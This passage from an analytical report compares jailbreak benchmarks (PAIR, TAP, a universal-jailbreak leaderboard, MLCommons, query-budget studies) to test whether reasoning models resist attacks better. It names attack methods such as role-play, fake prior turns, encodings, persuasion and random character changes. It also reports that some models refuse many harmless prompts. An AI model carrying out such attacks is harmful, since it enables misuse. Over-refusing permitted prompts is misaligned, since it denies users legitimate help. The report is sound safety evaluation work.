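| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 75 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
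| Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | 23 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 20 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1-0528 | 11 | 83.1 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 Mini | 0 | 68.4 | 73.7 |

The paper lists 522 requests for the jailbreak tests but gives no separate number for PAIR. Nearly all the PAIR scores are whole numbers, which suggests 100 requests per model, and R1's exact score of 11.11 fits 11 out of 99. The intervals below are based on 100 requests per model.

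The paper doesn't state whether reasoning was on. GPT-5 mini reasons by default, but Claude Haiku 4.5 does so only if the user turns reasoning on, so it may well have scored 96 without it. That would fit Bazinska and colleagues' finding that Haiku 4.5 was among the most secure models both with and without reasoning.

Deniz and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which may also have helped the reasoning models. If the chain of thought counted towards that limit, a model could run out of tokens before it wrote anything harmful, and the test would record this as resistance.

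For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table allows a comparison with the same developer's earlier chat model. Converted to attack success rates, where lower is safer, the changes are:

| Change of model | PAIR | Fixed templates | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 mini | 95% → 25% | 15.8% → 1.2% | 35.2% → 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% → 4% | 0.9% → 0.5% | 28.5% → 0.1% |

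Under PAIR, the success rate fell by 70 percentage points for OpenAI (95% interval 59 to 78) and by 55 for Anthropic (44 to 64). On fixed templates, it fell by 15 points for OpenAI and by less than half a point for Anthropic. The template results therefore showed almost no change between Anthropic's small models, even though PAIR succeeded against the older one on most requests.

For OpenAI's models, the success rate of template attacks fell by fewer percentage points than that of PAIR, but by a larger ratio, about thirteenfold compared with fourfold. Templates almost never worked on GPT-5 mini, while PAIR still succeeded on a quarter of the requests.

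The PAIR results don't allow the same comparison for the other developers. Grok 3 Mini is itself a reasoning model, and the published tables don't include DeepSeek's chat model V3. Google's models have only an average score over the three jailbreak tests, which was 50.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 49.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason, so Google's score improved a generation after its move to reasoning.

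Deniz and colleagues left the commercial models' safety filters on to test what users actually get, so filters could account for some of GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-4o. The team ran OpenAI's open reasoning models on its own servers, without those filters. Under PAIR, gpt-oss-120b scored 88 and gpt-oss-20b scored 72, so even without a filter, a model trained by OpenAI can evidently resist PAIR far better than GPT-4o does.

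The OpenAI models that resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o also responded properly to fewer harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look risky, GPT-4o responded properly to 93%, GPT-5 mini to 66% and gpt-oss-120b to only 15%. Some of the gain in resistance over GPT-4o probably comes from refusing more prompts of every kind. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 improved on Claude 3.5 Haiku in both jailbreak resistance and OR-Bench, where the share of proper responses rose from 20% to 81%. However, Haiku 4.5 refused more than its predecessor on two of the other three sets of harmless prompts.

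One pair of models in the same tables shares a starting model and differs only in later training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4 on the three jailbreak tests, and a version that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning averaged 43.9. The lower score agrees with most earlier results on distilled open models, which also became easier to jailbreak.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, which compared GPT-4o and o1 on chemistry requests, runs a public leaderboard of how well the leading models resist misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results, from tests in June and July.

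The leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, which are single attack recipes that work on many requests. A criminal with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to search for a new one for each question. FAR.AI looked for them in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. It wrote 72 requests for each area.

The attacks combine 67 building blocks, such as a role for the model to play, a fake earlier conversation or an encoding. FAR.AI put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Each combination then went through up to three stages:

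1. It faced eight requests in each area and had to succeed on at least half of an area's requests to continue there.
2. It faced 24 new requests in that area and again had to succeed on half.
3. It faced all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

None of the attacks adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI left out methods that do, such as PAIR, because running them thousands of times would cost too much.

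| Model | Reasoning level | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | medium in stage 1, high later | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium in stage 1, high later | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | extra high | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | high | 63 | 385 |

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is at least $14,200 in each area, if a universal jailbreak exists.

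Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is impressive, but up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be about 300,000.

Timm and colleagues also state that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model does more reasoning in which it could notice the trick, and a monitor that reads the reasoning has more evidence to use. They give this as their reason for testing at high settings, which should show each model near its best.

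Their data don't test the statement, because they report no model at two reasoning levels. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest level throughout and did worst, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium in the first stage and did best. But the models come from four different developers, so this isn't evidence against reasoning either. Running the same 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.5 at a low and a high reasoning setting would test the statement, and Grok 4.5 fails often enough for a difference to show.

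Filters affect the results more visibly. FAR.AI also sent its requests without any jailbreak and counted how many the developer's system blocked before the model produced anything. For Fable 5, the system blocked 100% in every area. Fable 5's clean record may therefore be due largely to its filter and be weak evidence of what the model would do if a request got through.

The biology results point the same way. Biology is the only area where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it is also where their filters were most active, blocking 81% to 100% of the plain requests. On explosives, where neither filter blocked anything, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, because it resisted every combination on explosives even though its system had blocked only 6% to 11% of the plain requests in advance.

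Every model on this leaderboard can reason, so the results can't be used to compare reasoning models with chat models. The leaderboard includes an older and a newer model from each of three developers, but only the Grok pair shows a difference, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either Claude model or either GPT model. In biology, the expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

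### The MLCommons benchmark and HELM Safety

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every request in plain and disguised forms. The results cover 11 known single-turn attacks, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't train against them.

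The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack

The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points (smaller is better).

This way of scoring would suit the question of reasoning well, because it separates a model that refuses more in general from one that resists jailbreaks better. DeepSeek's published figures from its own test give a resilience gap of 19 points for V3, 61 for R1, 8 for GPT-4o and 3 for o1. o1 led GPT-4o by 13 points on plain requests and by 18 points under jailbreaks, so most of its advantage under attack was one it already had on plain requests.

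The gap also has a weakness, because it can be small even when a model is unsafe. A model that answers 60% of plain requests and 65% of disguised ones, for example, has a gap of only 5 points. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons test had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that some models may have failed to understand the disguised request or refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak.

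MLCommons compares models by size, not by whether they reason. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points. The average over all eight was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. With only eight models, something other than size could explain the difference, and the published findings don't show whether reasoning played a part.

Academic leaderboards add little on o1 and o3-mini. Stanford's HELM Safety is one of the best known. Deniz and colleagues report that it combines five tests: HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests, XSTest, BBQ and a set of red-team prompts from Anthropic. Three of these don't involve jailbreaks: Simple Safety Tests uses direct harmful requests, XSTest checks for unnecessary refusals, and BBQ measures social bias. A model's average on HELM Safety is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. The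 tables in the aiXamine paper list neither o1 nor o3-mini, and they don't mark any Claude model as thinking.

### TAP against Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

The largest test of recent Claude models comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extends the institute's earlier red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to a newer model, Fable 5.1. It uses 7,826 harmful requests and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree.

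| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion (one rewording, no feedback) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. A single persuasive rewording worked on it almost as often as a full TAP search did, and 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised the attacks' success rates somewhat. But a stronger attacker should have raised them for every type of request, yet TAP's success rate on requests that endanger children fell by nearly half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

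Fable 5's low TAP success rate mostly reflects how often it returned nothing. Across the TAP and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 responded 91% of the time, Fable 5.1 76% and Fable 5 56%. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. An empty response protects the public as well as a refusal does, but it may come from a filter rather than the model itself. Under persuasion, the differences remained when counting only attempts that got a response, so the models themselves seem to differ there.

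All three models can think before they answer, but Franco doesn't report the thinking settings or compare the models with a chat model. The study therefore shows how often known attacks still work on recent Claude models, but not whether thinking affected the results.

### Rates per attempt and rates per request

Comparing Opus 4.8's 8.5% under TAP with the 20% that the Pennsylvania and Cisco team measured for o1-preview requires knowing what each figure counts. Without that information, the figures don't establish that Opus 4.8 is more than twice as hard to jailbreak.

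Suppose an attack sends 20 prompts for each of 100 requests and gets exactly one harmful answer for 40 of the requests. Its success rate is 40% per request (40 of 100) but 2% per attempt (40 of 2,000). Someone who compared this 2% with another model's per-request rate of 40% would wrongly think the first model was 20 times as safe.

Converting between the rate per attempt and the rate per request requires knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If the same 40 harmful answers had all come from two easy requests, the rate per attempt would still be 2%, but the rate per request would also be 2%.

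Franco's study reports all its rates as successes per attempt, but what counts as an attempt varies by row. For TAP, one attempt is a whole search on one request, so there are 7,826 attempts for 7,826 requests. The TAP rates of 5% to 9% are therefore effectively rates per request, like the 20% for o1-preview.

Each request counts as six attempts, one per fixed disguise. Against Opus 4.8, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded, or 0.17%. The disguises therefore broke between 14 requests (0.18%), if the successes were concentrated in as few requests as possible, and 80 requests (1.02%), if each success came from a different request. The true rate per request could be up to six times the published figure, but even that is far below TAP's 8.52%, so the conclusion that fixed disguises hardly work anymore still holds.

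Even when two rates are both measured per request, they can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Franco's TAP search went three rounds deep and kept at most four branches after each round, so a longer search might have succeeded on more requests. Franco's requests also covered a wider range of topics than HarmBench's, including medical advice and copyright. The comparison of Opus 4.8 with o1-preview fails because of these differences, not because of the label.

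### What a shared query budget changes

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, tried to remove one of these differences by giving every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model. Each answer from the target counts as one call, including refusals and blocked answers. They could then give a success rate for a stated limit, such as the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within 20 or 100 calls.

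The number of calls allowed can change which attack ranks higher. On Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which sends many copies of a request with random changes to the characters, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

The study also contains a comparison that bears directly on OpenAI's claim. It ran the same attacks on GPT-4o and on the two gpt-oss reasoning models, with 200 HarmBench requests and reasoning at the highest setting. The table shows the success rates within 100 calls, except for CodeAttack, which has only eight templates:

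| Attack | GPT-4o (chat) | Less resistant gpt-oss model | More resistant gpt-oss model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 85.0% | 58.0% | 22.5% |
| PAIR | 78.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| CodeAttack (programming tasks) | 89.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| ReNeLLM (rewording inside a scenario) | 98.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 92.0% | 71.0% |

Under PAIR and TAP, both reasoning models were clearly harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. The smallest of the four gaps is 27 points, with an interval of about 19 to 35. A hidden filter can't explain these gaps, because the team ran the gpt-oss models from their published weights, and GPT-4o was the only model in the table that could have had a filter in front of it.

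The reasoning models' lead over GPT-4o disappears under the other attacks. CodeAttack and ReNeLLM succeeded on nearly every request against all three models, and Best-of-N worked better on the reasoning models than on GPT-4o. Even with the same developer, requests, judge and maximum number of calls, whether the reasoning models are safer depends on the attack. Most of the outside evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from PAIR and TAP, the attacks where the reasoning models look best.

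The limit of 100 calls per request probably affects the size of the gap too. TAP used an average of 28 calls per request on GPT-4o, and 61 and 86 on the gpt-oss models. It usually finished well before the limit on GPT-4o, but often used all 100 calls without success on the reasoning models. A higher limit could raise the success rate on GPT-4o by at most 15 points, but could raise the rates on the reasoning models by much more.

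One reason to distrust the absolute figures is that He and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 3,072 tokens per response. At the highest setting, a model can spend that many on reasoning alone, and an answer cut off by the limit would look safe. This can't have happened very often, though, or ReNeLLM would not have reached 97% and more.

The team also ran TAP, with a budget of 20 calls, on three newer commercial models. It succeeded on 50% of 100 JailbreakBench requests to GPT-5, 43% to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did worse than Claude in two other tests. On the AI Security Leaderboard, the same Gemini model had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, while two Claude models had none. In aiXamine, PAIR succeeded on 80% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and 4% to Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used different Claude models, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.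 The developers' filters, the subject of the requests and the kind of attack probably all contribute.

### When everything changes at once

The 2026 comparisons span a longer period than comparisons of o1 with GPT-4o, which was still OpenAI's current chat model when o1 appeared. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, OpenAI added reasoning but also changed the training data, the safety training, the model's size and very likely the filters. The 70-point gain under PAIR is the combined effect of all these changes, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of reasoning alone.

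Several of the new models in these tests are their developers' smaller ones, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the MLCommons results, smaller models lost more of their safety under attack. If that holds for commercial models, GPT-5 mini's result understates how much resistance to attack OpenAI gained between GPT-4o and the full GPT-5. But the mini version's 25% comes from PAIR and the full version's 50% from TAP, so comparing them can't show whether the full version is more resistant.

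Changes in training between versions can affect jailbreak resistance as much as reasoning is supposed to. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can both use reasoning, yet persuasion worked on one 18 times as often as on the other. In Anthropic's own figures for 2025, Sonnet 4 with thinking off was harder to jailbreak than Sonnet 3.7 with thinking on. Because neighbouring versions can differ this much, a comparison across several years can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

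The missing test is small and could be done by running the same 100 requests on GPT-5 mini at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. PAIR succeeded against GPT-5 mini on about 25% of requests, so the rate could rise or fall. Using 100 requests would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to about 43%, and a few hundred would detect smaller differences. Haiku 4.5 would be a poorer choice because its rate is 4%, which leaves almost no room for thinking to lower it.
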